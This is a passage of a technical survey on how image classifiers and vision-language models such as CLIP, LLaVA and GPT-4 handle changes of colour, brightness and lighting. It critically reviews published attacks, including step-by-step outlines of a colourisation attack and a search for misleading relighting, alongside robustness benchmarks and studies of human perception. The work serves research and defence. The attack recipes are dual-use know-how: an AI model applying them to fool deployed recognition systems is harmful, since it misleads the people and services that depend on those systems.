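Shamsabadi and colleagues changed the top label of 91.7% of the 3,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, 93.4% with a ResNet-18 and 99.5% with AlexNet. These percentages are of all the images, including those the classifier had already mislabelled.

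ColorFool images also fooled other networks more often than fine pixel patterns did. Those made against ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 in 34.8% of cases and AlexNet in 59.2%, compared with 12.3% and 8.7% for a basic iterated form of FGSM. ColorFool images made against AlexNet fooled ResNet-50 in only 11.4% of cases. AlexNet is the least accurate of the three networks, so its 59.2% may partly reflect a general sensitivity to large colour changes. Testing AlexNet on random recolourings that were not selected to fool a classifier would help show how much this sensitivity contributes.

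Defences against fine patterns did little against ColorFool. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training combined with a method that pushes the classes further apart inside the network cut the iterated FGSM attack's success rate from 96.9% to 50.0%, but ColorFool's rose from 99.4% to 99.9%. JPEG compression and other filters left ColorFool's success rate above 60% in every test, probably because its colour changes are smooth.

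Bhattad and colleagues gave the attacker finer control by using a colourisation network, a model that adds plausible colours to a greyscale photograph. The network takes the photograph's lightness and a set of hints, which are small patches of colour at chosen positions. A red hint on an umbrella can turn the whole umbrella red, because the network has learned that colours usually stay within an object's edges.

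The attack works as follows:

1. Keep the photograph's lightness and discard its colours.
2. Divide the picture into eight groups of similar colours, and find the four groups whose colours the network can predict most confidently. Grey roads are predictable, for example, but umbrellas are not.
3. Place 50 hints with the true colours in those four groups, so that they stay close to the original.
4. Use the target classifier's gradient to adjust the colours and positions of the hints until the classifier gives the label that the attacker wants.

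Bhattad and colleagues tested this on photographs from ten ImageNet classes that the classifiers had labelled correctly. With full access to the classifier, they got it to give the wrong label they had chosen for 99.78% of images with a ResNet-50, 99.83% with a DenseNet-121 and 100% with a VGG-19. The uniform shift had a success rate of 1.2%, but it used neither gradients nor separate colours for different regions. When they tested the images on another of the three networks, the success rate fell to between 18% and 31%.

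The paper describes the attack as robust to adversarial training, but the evidence is weak. Images made against the ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-152 in 12.5% of cases and an ordinary one in 14.1%. The training made little difference, but the attack seldom worked even without it.

In another version, the researchers used no hints and let the attack alter the colourisation network itself, which produced unrealistic colours. When the target label was "golf cart", the whole picture took on a green tint, and when it was "tench", a fish, a grey road turned blue. Grass and water are common in photographs of golf carts and fish, so the classifier had probably learned to associate green and blue with those labels. This interpretation is based on a few examples, which don't show how much colour matters.

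### How much recent models depend on colour

The attacks above date from 2018 and 2019, and their success rates apply to the networks of that time. Newer studies mostly test ordinary or deliberately unusual colours instead of searching for those that cause the most errors, so their results cannot be compared directly with the earlier success rates.

*The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) reports that a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet reached 73.9% accuracy on colour photographs and 62.4% on greyscale versions. Removing all colour lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, but the network could still classify most images from shape, texture and shading. Rotating the hue of the whole image also sharply reduced accuracy at some angles.

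They then trained a second ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from event-camera data. An event camera records changes in brightness and tends to capture edges. The new network scored 69.7% in colour and 64.6% in greyscale, a drop of only 5.1 points. But on ordinary photographs, where colour is often a useful clue, it scored 4.2 points lower than the first ResNet-34.

Colour can matter much more when the classes have typical colours. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, on 37 classes of fruit. Its accuracy was 81.02% on the standard test set and 51.25% on unusually coloured examples. For instance, its scores for a yellow aubergine favoured yellow things such as lemons. Better text prompts raised the two accuracies to 85.63% and 55.09%, but the gap remained about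 30 percentage points.

The paper's claim that colour caused the whole drop is hard to establish, because the unusual examples came from web searches for phrases such as "purple lemon". Those pictures may also have differed from the standard set in style, background or variety of fruit. The test used CLIP's ResNet-50 version, which dates from 2021.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, controlled for this by recolouring the same pictures. They took 493 images with questions whose answers did not depend on colour. They made nine versions of each image by shifting the hue of the whole image, the object the question was about or the largest unrelated region by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A model passed only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine versions.

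GPT-4o passed on 46.2% of the images, Gemini 2 Flash on 70.7% and the open model InternVL2.5-78B on 86.2%. Asking the two commercial models to reason step by step raised their scores to 69.9% and 73.6%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores do not represent the current state of the art.

A score of 46.2% does not mean that recolouring changed the answer on the other 53.8% of images, because a model also fails if it gets the original wrong. Passing also requires a correct answer on every version of an image, so a model that had a 95% chance of being right on each version, independently of the others, would pass on only about 60% of the images.

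### Which tasks need colour

In the same benchmark, Liang and colleagues converted pictures to greyscale for questions about colour. Most models got worse at most of these tasks, such as finding an object of a named colour. But most improved on colour illusions and spotting camouflaged animals, where colour is misleading. Results were mixed for counting colours and reading numbers hidden in coloured dots.

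A model can also fail to use colour when a task requires it. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP was fairly good at naming the colour of a brightly coloured object, but when the object was black, white or grey, CLIP usually named the colour of the background.

The right remedy therefore depends on the task. Counting chairs or judging which of two objects is closer does not require their true colours, so a designer can train a model to ignore hue. Reading a chemical test strip or checking whether a tomato is ripe does, so it makes more sense to correct the white balance and keep the colour. Object recognition depends partly on colour, as the 11.5-point loss in greyscale shows.

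Some researchers build tolerance to colour changes into the network's design. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) describes networks in which a shift of hue or saturation in the image produces a matching shift in the internal features. The last layer combines the features across all the shifts, so the label does not depend on which shift occurred. In one test, the networks are trained on scenes with only warm colours and then shown a cold-coloured object in a warm scene. This is harder because no single shift of the whole image can produce that change. Region-by-region attacks also rely on changing colours differently in different parts of an image.

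Expression labels mostly describe the shape and position of the mouth, eyes and brows, so an emotion recogniser should need little information about hue. A developer can check this by converting the test faces to greyscale and measuring how many of the recogniser's predictions change.

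## Changes of brightness, shade and lighting

Converting a photograph to greyscale removes its colours but keeps its pattern of light and dark. A change of lighting can leave that pattern nearly intact or change it substantially. Dimming a room's only lamp darkens everything by the same factor, so a cheek stays twice as bright as the shadow beside it. Moving the lamp brightens some surfaces and darkens others, and can shift the nose's shadow from one side to the other. Most robustness benchmarks test uniform changes in brightness, which are easier to produce.

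### Brightness and contrast in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich sorted the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. They classed brightness as weather, because daylight varies, and contrast as a digital effect. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every test photograph has 75 altered versions.

A brightness change adds a fixed amount to every pixel. A contrast change moves every pixel towards the image's mean, m:

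new value = m + k(x − m)

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.48 and 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.1 gives 0.58 and 0.50, so the gap is still 0.08, or about 20 steps out of 255. Scaling the contrast by k = 0.3 shrinks the gap to 0.024, or about six steps, and makes any edge there much fainter. Adding brightness removes a gap only where both pixels reach the maximum, as when 0.95 and 0.92 both become 1.

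Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, the oldest network in their comparison:

CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

CE stands for corruption error. E₁ to E₅ are the tested network's error rates at the five severities of one corruption, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a lower score is better.

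A corruption error is a model's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, though it is easy to misread as the error rate itself. ResNet-50 scored 57 for brightness, so it made 57% as many errors as AlexNet. AlexNet's average error was 56.5%, so ResNet-50 mislabelled about 32% of the images. The last column below converts the other scores to error rates in the same way.

| Change | AlexNet's error rate | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's error rate |
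|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | – | 23.9% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | about 32% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | about 61% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | about 62% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | about 74% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | about 71% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | about 77% |

Brightness changes added about 8 percentage points to ResNet-50's error rate, while contrast changes added about 37, nearly as many as defocus blur.

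ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7, but much of its advantage over AlexNet came from being more accurate to begin with. Relative mCE subtracts each network's error on clean images before comparing them. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on this measure, so corruptions reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced AlexNet's. Brightness was the clearest exception, with a relative score of 62, the lowest of the 15 corruptions. Contrast scored 89.

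The brightness score probably understates the difficulty of a dim room. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in low light. ImageNet-C tests noise and brightness separately, but a real photograph taken at night may have both problems.

When brightness changed slightly, ResNet-50's label changed between neighbouring frames about 3% of the time, a rate called the flip probability. Each sequence has more than 30 frames, so the label changed nearly once per sequence on average, though a few unstable photographs may account for many of the changes.

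One remedy evens out the contrast within small regions before classification. After five more rounds of training on images treated this way, ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 74.5, and its error on clean images also fell slightly. The extra training may have contributed to this small gain.

### Foundation models under everyday edits

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and many current systems instead use a foundation model, a large network that turns a picture into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify the picture or estimate distances in it. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's CLIP and two of Meta's DINO v2 under nine common changes, including brightness, contrast, blur and JPEG compression.

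The first test measured how far each change moves the embedding, which needs no labels. The embeddings all have a length of 1, so they lie on a sphere. One measure is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the largest angle between the embeddings of any two altered versions of a picture. It is 0 if all the embeddings are identical and 1 if two of them point in opposite directions.

This measure considers only two embeddings at a time. If three embeddings are spaced evenly around a circle, 120° apart, they are about as scattered as they can be, but the measure gives only 0.75 because the cosine of 120° is −0.5. The researchers therefore proposed DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, which is 1 in this example. In practice, the two measures supported the same conclusions.

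Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for a large CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINO v2 model of the same size. If the two embeddings furthest apart set the radius, these correspond to angles of about 10° and 4°. Under defocus blur, CLIP had the smaller radius, at 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINO v2. Embeddings from vision transformers moved less than those from ResNets of similar size under every change. Embeddings generally moved more in larger CLIP models than in smaller ones, but less in the larger DINO v2 model, so size alone does not predict robustness.

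Liu and colleagues conclude that the models generally lack robustness, but the effect on accuracy was often modest. The table gives the average accuracy of a large CLIP model without extra training and of the larger DINO v2 model with a simple classifier added. Food101 contains photographs of 101 kinds of dish.

| Change | CLIP, ImageNet | DINO v2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINO v2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
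| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Brightness | 66.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |

Brightness changes lowered scores by 0.9 to 2.1 points on ImageNet and by 3.3 to 3.6 points on Food101. Dishes may differ in finer details than most ImageNet classes do, which could explain the larger drop on Food101, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

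Lowering contrast harmed performance less than changing brightness in these tests, the reverse of the ImageNet-C result. The most likely reason is that the contrast changes were milder here. Even the strongest setting kept 30% of each pixel's difference from the mean, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". The newer models may also tolerate low contrast better, but these tests can't separate the two explanations.

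Changes that moved embeddings further generally reduced accuracy more. Across the nine changes, the correlation between average radius and average loss of accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on the model and the pictures. A developer could therefore use unlabelled photographs to find out which changes are likely to reduce accuracy most.

The proposed remedy is to train the model further so that a picture and its altered version get similar embeddings. Writing f for the original model, f′ for the new one and P(x) for the altered picture, training minimises the average over many pictures of

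−cos(f′(x), f′(P(x))) − λ cos(f(x), f′(x))

In this formula, cos means the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The first term rewards stability, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the new model close to the original. Without the second, training could succeed by giving every picture the same embedding. With λ at 0, the radius was just 0.01, but accuracy fell to 0.16%. With λ at 1, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 67.99%, close to the original model's 68.4%.

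This training altered images with JPEG compression by default, so the result provides little evidence about lighting. The reported improvements are also in the embeddings, and steadier embeddings do not guarantee that the model labels more of the altered photographs correctly.

### What happens when the lamp moves

On a matte surface, the brightness produced by a distant lamp is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp. This cosine law determines much of the shading on a face.

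Take a patch of cheek that faces 20° away from the lamp. If the head turns until the angle is 70°, the patch keeps this share of its brightness:

cos 70° / cos 20° = 0.342 / 0.940 ≈ 0.36

The skin in the first section reflected 60% of red light under a lamp of strength 0.8. Its red value would fall by about 64%, from 0.45 to 0.16, or from about 115 to 42 on the 0–255 scale, before the camera applies its tone curve. Light from walls and windows reduces the loss, to about 52% if it adds 0.2 to both cosines.

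The same law means that moving a lamp can change the contours in an image of a face that stays still. Suppose a patch of cheek faces 20° from the lamp and the side of the nose faces 70° from it. The cheek is then about 2.7 times as bright as the nose. If the lamp moves a quarter of the way round the head, the two angles can swap, which makes the nose about 2.7 times as bright as the cheek and reverses the contrast where they meet. Dimming the lamp cannot reverse the contrast, because it multiplies the brightness of both patches by the same number.

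Moving a lamp causes more difficulty than dimming it for a classifier that relies on differences between neighbouring pixels. Shallow folds round the mouth and eyes, which are important for emotion recognition, may show clearly under light from the side and almost disappear under light from the front.

### Searching for misleading light

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, built an attack that changes the lighting of a whole scene. They call it the Illumination Transformation Attack. It describes each light by four numbers, namely its horizontal and vertical position in the picture, its intensity I and its radius r. The light's contribution at a distance d from its centre is

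I × exp(−d² / 2r²)

A light's contribution falls to 61% of its peak at a distance of one radius and to 14% at two radii. The attack adds up three such lights, so it searches over 12 numbers, compared with 150,528 for a typical pixel attack.

The combined light pattern guides IC-Light, a program for relighting, which means re-rendering an image as if its light sources had moved or changed. IC-Light is a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it in steps. Calculating a gradient through all those steps is impractical, so the attack searches by trial and selection:

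1. Draw 20 sets of lights at random from a probability distribution.
2. Relight the photograph with each set.
3. Score the results. A good score requires a low probability for the correct label, a picture that still resembles the original, and lights that are not too close together.
4. Shift the distribution towards the best sets and draw again, for up to 200 rounds.

The attack can take 4,000 relit pictures for one photograph. The researchers tested it on four versions of CLIP, each choosing among 80 labels, with 300 photographs of everyday objects from 30 categories. For comparison, they also relit the photographs with random lights.

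| Model | Original photographs | Random lights | Searched lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

The paper gives an attack success rate of 54% for OpenCLIP. This appears to be the percentage of all images that OpenCLIP mislabelled after the attack, including the 3% it had mislabelled before.

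EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four models, lost the least accuracy, and the researchers suggest that size may help. But Meta-CLIP and OpenAI CLIP use networks of equal size, and Meta-CLIP lost 34 points while OpenAI CLIP lost 42, so training matters too.

The researchers then tested the relit pictures, which they had made to fool CLIP encoders, on models that answer in sentences. This was a transfer attack, though LLaVA-1.6 contains one of those encoders. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on questions about the pictures fell from 64% to 50% with random lights and 43% with lights chosen by search. GPT-4's score for how well its captions matched the pictures fell from 72.1% to 69.2% with random lights and 61.6% with searched ones. LLaVA-1.6 dates from 2024, so newer models may not show the same losses.

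### The light or the relighting program?

Random lights account for 26 of the 51 points that OpenCLIP lost, and 26 of the 42 that OpenAI CLIP lost. Such a large loss from lights chosen without any search is surprising, since the same OpenAI CLIP network lost only 2.1 points in the 2026 study of foundation models when the brightness of ImageNet photographs changed. The two tests used different images and labels, but a gap this large still needs an explanation.

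Uneven light may be much harder for the classifier than uniform brightness, as the cosine law suggests. Alternatively, IC-Light may damage the picture. It is a diffusion model, so it regenerates every part of the picture, including parts that the new light barely reaches, and may smooth away a texture or alter a small object. The classifier's mistakes would then come from these alterations rather than from the lighting.

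There is some evidence that relighting damaged the pictures. GPT-4o rated their naturalness on a four-point scale. The original photographs averaged 3.65, randomly relit versions averaged between 2.24 and 2.56, and versions relit by searching for errors averaged between 2.11 and 2.17. Random relighting therefore accounted for most of the loss in naturalness. The lower ratings do not prove that objects changed, because odd lighting could also have lowered them.

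Liu and colleagues tried to limit the problem by penalising pictures whose features differed too much from the original's, and report that the content stayed the same in the examples they show. A more direct check, missing from the main results, would be to pass each photograph through IC-Light with its original lighting and measure accuracy again. Any loss of accuracy would then come from the program. People could also label the relit pictures to check that the right answer had not changed.

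The lights only approximate real ones. Their positions are points on the picture, with no depth, so IC-Light has to estimate how light would fall on the objects. The results are good evidence that these relit pictures fool CLIP, but weaker evidence that a lamp in a real room would fool it.

### Relighting faces

A less intrusive method exists for faces. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, started from the same idea as the first section, that a pixel is reflectance multiplied by shading. They estimated the shape of the face and its lighting, then computed

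new image = old image × (new shading / old shading)

The division removes the old shading and leaves the reflectance unchanged. The method describes the light with nine numbers, and shading of this kind varies smoothly, so the method can do little to alter a nose or a mouth. Errors in the estimated shape can still produce shading that no real lamp would.

Face recognition identifies whose face a picture shows, usually by comparing the picture's embedding with that of a reference photograph. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that two pictures of the same person get a higher similarity score than two pictures of different people. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system scores 1.

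On photographs of celebrities, FaceNet had an AUC of 0.9965. When each of the nine lighting numbers could change by up to 0.4, random changes lowered the AUC to 0.9928 and changes found by search lowered it to 0.8952. At a limit of 0.8, the AUC was 0.9506 with random changes and 0.7245 with searched ones. These limits apply to the lighting and do not correspond to a limit on pixel changes. The paper gives two different descriptions of the program that rendered the random lights, so rendering may explain part of the gap between random and searched changes. At the larger limit, automatic measures of image quality also got worse, especially for the searched lights.

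Pictures made to fool FaceNet also affected two other systems. At the 0.8 limit, ArcFace's AUC fell from 0.9459 to 0.7300 and CosFace's from 0.9613 to 0.7328. Random light had a smaller effect on both.

The researchers then reproduced one misleading light with a real lamp on a robotic arm. A volunteer's similarity to a reference photograph was 0.71 under the original light. It fell to 0.31 in the computed picture but only to 0.59 under the real lamp, so the actual drop was less than a third of the predicted one. The test shows that the effect can occur under a real lamp, but one volunteer is too few to estimate how often it would.

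### Coloured light in a real room

Other attacks use a small patch of coloured light. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) first added such a patch digitally to the 300 photographs from the Illumination Transformation Attack. They searched for its best shape, colour and position, then projected similar patches onto real objects.

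In the digital test, the patch reduced accuracy to between 11% and 36% on the four versions of CLIP, compared with 46% to 84% after whole-scene relighting. The patch was half transparent, so it partly covered what was beneath it. It also had sharp edges, unlike most changes in room lighting. The main results don't include patches of random colour and position, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from searching for the patch's colour and position.

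For the physical test, Zhao and colleagues filmed objects for five to seven seconds and counted the misclassified frames. They report a rate for each successful example, but no overall rate across all attempts. OpenAI CLIP had the lowest accuracy in the digital test, at 11%, but was among the models that misclassified objects less often under real light. Digital results are therefore a poor guide to which model would be safest in a real room.

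### Face recognition under ordinary changes

In the attacks above, the attacker chooses the light that does the most harm. In *OODFace* (2024), Kang, Chen and colleagues instead applied 20 fixed changes, or corruptions, to photographs of faces, each at five levels of severity. They tested 19 face-recognition models on 6,000 pairs of pictures, asking whether each pair showed the same person.

Brightness changes lowered average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and 12 of the 19 models lost less than one point. A colour shift across the whole picture, similar to a white-balance error, reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 points. The researchers suggest that ordinary face collections already contain some of these variations, so training on them has made the models less sensitive to such changes.

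Changes in contrast lowered AdaFace's accuracy by 0.7 points and ShuffleNet-v2's by 15.3, although both were more than 99% accurate on the original pictures. Noise often reduced accuracy even more. With salt-and-pepper noise, the accuracy of the original ShuffleNet fell to 59.5%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

Kang and colleagues also tested three commercial services, which could reject a picture if they found no face in it. When the contrast was changed, Aliyun's service rejected 35.0% of the test samples. It was right on 99.8% of the samples it accepted, but on only 64.9% of all samples if rejections count as failures. Tencent's service rejected 4.6% and was right on 94.8% of all samples. Brightness changes caused few rejections, at most 2.0% for any service.

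These results are consistent with those of the relighting attacks. *OODFace* changes brightness and colour in much the same way across the whole face, so the shadows stay in place. The relighting attacks move the shadows and select the most harmful arrangement. Ordinary side light is an intermediate case, because it moves the shadows but is not chosen to cause errors. The most direct way to measure its effect is to photograph the same people with a real lamp in several positions, which avoids any errors that a relighting program might add.

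## What people notice, and when a changed image deserves a new label

Researchers often call a perturbation imperceptible because it stays within a budget such as 8/255, without showing the altered picture to anyone. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and one-fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

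"Imperceptible" can mean that people cannot tell the altered picture from the original side by side, or only that they do not suspect the altered one when they see it alone. A slightly yellowed photograph of a dog might look different from the original but still pass for an ordinary indoor photograph. Even an obvious change can leave the correct label intact, since a dog tinted bright green is still a dog. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that an adversarial example only has to cause a mistake and need not be invisible.

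### Formulas that stand in for the eye

The ℓp norms combine the changes to all the channels into one number:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the ℓp norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, and as p grows it approaches the ℓ∞ norm. All of these norms compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image. So if a photograph has a sharp vertical edge between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes some values from 0 to 255, the largest ℓ∞ change possible.

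People often miss such a shift. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed 30 people pairs of photographs side by side and asked whether they were the same. They answered "same" 80.7% of the time for a one-pixel shift and 93.3% of the time for identical pairs. The participants knew that some pictures might be shifted, which probably made them more alert than usual. The norms can also understate a visible change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing an important edge can change what people see while barely changing the norm.

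Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two pictures by their average brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's mean and σ² its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. If a window contains dark and light stripes, each one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps dark and light. The means and variances stay the same but the covariance changes sign, so SSIM drops from 1 to nearly −1, even though a person would see the same stripes.

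Learned perceptual distance, or LPIPS, passes both pictures through a neural network and adds up the differences between their features, using weights learned from people's judgements. Ghildyal and Liu tested whether LPIPS and other measures tolerate small shifts. They used each measure to determine which of two distorted pictures was closer to a reference, then shifted the distorted pictures and counted how often the result reversed.

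| Measure | Agreement with people | Choices reversed, 1-pixel shift | Choices reversed, 3-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 62.9% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| SSIM | 61.4% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| LPIPS | 68.6% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| LPIPS, redesigned for shifts | 70.5% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

LPIPS matched people's judgements more often than the two older measures did, but a one-pixel shift still reversed some of its choices. On smaller images, 64 pixels wide, the shift reversed 6.8% of its choices.

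Colour difference, or ΔE, is the distance between two colours in the Lab space that ColorFool uses. In its simplest form it is

ΔE = √((ΔL)² + (Δa)² + (Δb)²)

Averaging ΔE over all the pixels gives one score for the whole picture but doesn't show where the colour changed. A tint of 6 units across a whole portrait gives an average of 6, and so does a change of 24 units to the face alone if the face fills a quarter of the picture. The tint could pass for warmer lighting, but the recoloured face would probably look ill or painted.

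*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) examines how far a picture can shift, rotate, change size or take on the colour of a different light before people notice. It compares these human thresholds with six image quality measures, including SSIM and four based on neural networks, but not ΔE. People were less sensitive to the colour of the light than to rotation, and none of the six measures matched people on all four changes.

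LPIPS did better in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which compared seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how visible the changes were to people. It may therefore be good at separating strong attacks from weak ones, but it may not be able to pick out the most suspicious picture from a single attack.

### Asking people directly

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 346 paid online participants, who first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they could pick out altered pictures. Each then rated 106 pictures, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were untouched ImageNet photographs, 50 were produced by a single adversarial attack, and six were attention checks.

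Three of the six attacks change colours: Hosseini and Poovendran's uniform shift of hue and saturation, Bhattad and colleagues' colourisation attack, and Natural Color Fool, which recolours regions using colours from real scenes. The other three use diffusion models to alter the picture. The target was a ResNet-50 hardened against pixel changes of up to 4/255. Success rates below are shares of the 2,966 photographs that the model labelled correctly before the attacks.

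| Attack | Participants | Success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Altered pictures rated "modified", at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour shift | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 53% |
| Colourisation | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 83% |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 84% |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 69% |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 25% |
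| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 57% |

The study reports average ratings, not how often people spotted the altered pictures. The last column shows the minimum share of negative ratings ("probably" or "definitely modified") that each average implies. Since no rating can be below −2, an average of −1.69 requires at least 84% of the ratings to be negative. The true shares could be much higher, especially for AdvPP.

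Fazlija and colleagues then tested whether altered and real pictures looked equally real. They used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the average ratings differ by no more than 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test wouldn't be enough, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Even for AdvPP, the subtlest attack, the average ratings differed by 1.11 points.

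The participants were looking for alterations, so a casual viewer would probably notice fewer. The colours looked more obvious than in the original papers, and Fazlija and colleagues suggest one reason may be that the attacks had to make larger changes to fool a hardened network. Attacks on an ordinary network could be harder to see. Natural Color Fool had the highest success rate and the most visible changes, while AdvPP had the lowest success rate and the least visible changes. This looks like a trade-off, but six attacks are too few to establish one.

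Neither automatic measures nor GPT-4o proved a safe substitute for human raters. The researchers compared 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with human ratings of individual pictures. For the uniform colour shift, the best correlation was 0.46, from TOPIQ, and SSIM's was only 0.07. For the other five attacks, no measure's correlation was above 0.27. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the colour-altered pictures but to only 29% of those from AdvPP.

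### How far small changes sway people

People can notice a pattern without it affecting their answer, and they might also be affected by a pattern they don't notice. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for machines also mislead people. They made perturbations that turn "cat" into "dog", "spider" into "snake" or "broccoli" into "cabbage", and vice versa, using ten networks. Each network had an added layer that imitates the eye's blurred peripheral vision. The perturbation budget was 32/255, which is visible but too small to change the label for someone with time to look.

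Thirty-eight people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels. For comparison, some pictures had the same perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but almost never fooled the networks. Most people made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up (22 of 35 with pets, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with vegetables). In another test, neither label was correct, and more than half the time people chose the one the perturbation targeted.

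*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for what appear to be the same data. The error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the crafted pattern than with the flipped one, and Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread, was 0.66. The perturbation may have caused some of this difference by covering useful details. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made errors on 13.5% of the crafted pictures and 8.9% of the flipped ones.

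Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran new experiments with smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, a truck. Across the four budgets, they chose the version altered towards the label in question 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

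With perturbations limited to 2/255, people chose that version in 52% of trials, and a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it in 85.3%. The human effect was reliable but small (Cohen's d = 0.18), at two more choices per hundred than chance, on a question that couldn't be answered from the omelette itself. In a separate test, people made few errors when asked only to name the object, even at 16/255.

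A rough calculation shows why such a bias rarely changes a person's label. Moving from 50% to 52% multiplies the odds of an answer by 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08. If someone is 99% sure that a picture shows an omelette and not a cat, multiplying the odds of "cat" by 1.08 lowers that confidence only to about 98.9%. In a network, however, the perturbation can make "cat" the top label.

Researchers disagree about how similarly people and machines interpret these images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict which label a machine would give, even for pictures resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. With tighter controls, agreement fell almost to chance. People may also predict a machine's label without seeing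 that object in the picture. The paired-picture experiments are better evidence of a shared sensitivity, because the perturbations were small and people chose differently from the same pair when the question changed.

### When the right answer changes

An attack has caused an error only if the old label is still right. Fazlija and colleagues write this condition as

argmax P_H(y | x) = argmax P_H(y | x′)

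P_H(y | x) is the share of people who give label y to picture x, and "argmax" picks the most common label. This label must be the same for the original and the altered picture. The definition also assumes that the original has exactly one correct label.

The label "cat" on a photograph can be checked against the animal that was in front of the camera, but an expression label records what observers see in the face. Suppose seven of ten observers label a face "fear" and three label it "surprise". After someone moves the lamp, four say "fear" and six say "surprise". An emotion recogniser that changes its answer to "surprise" now agrees with most observers, but a test that uses the old label would count the new answer as an error.

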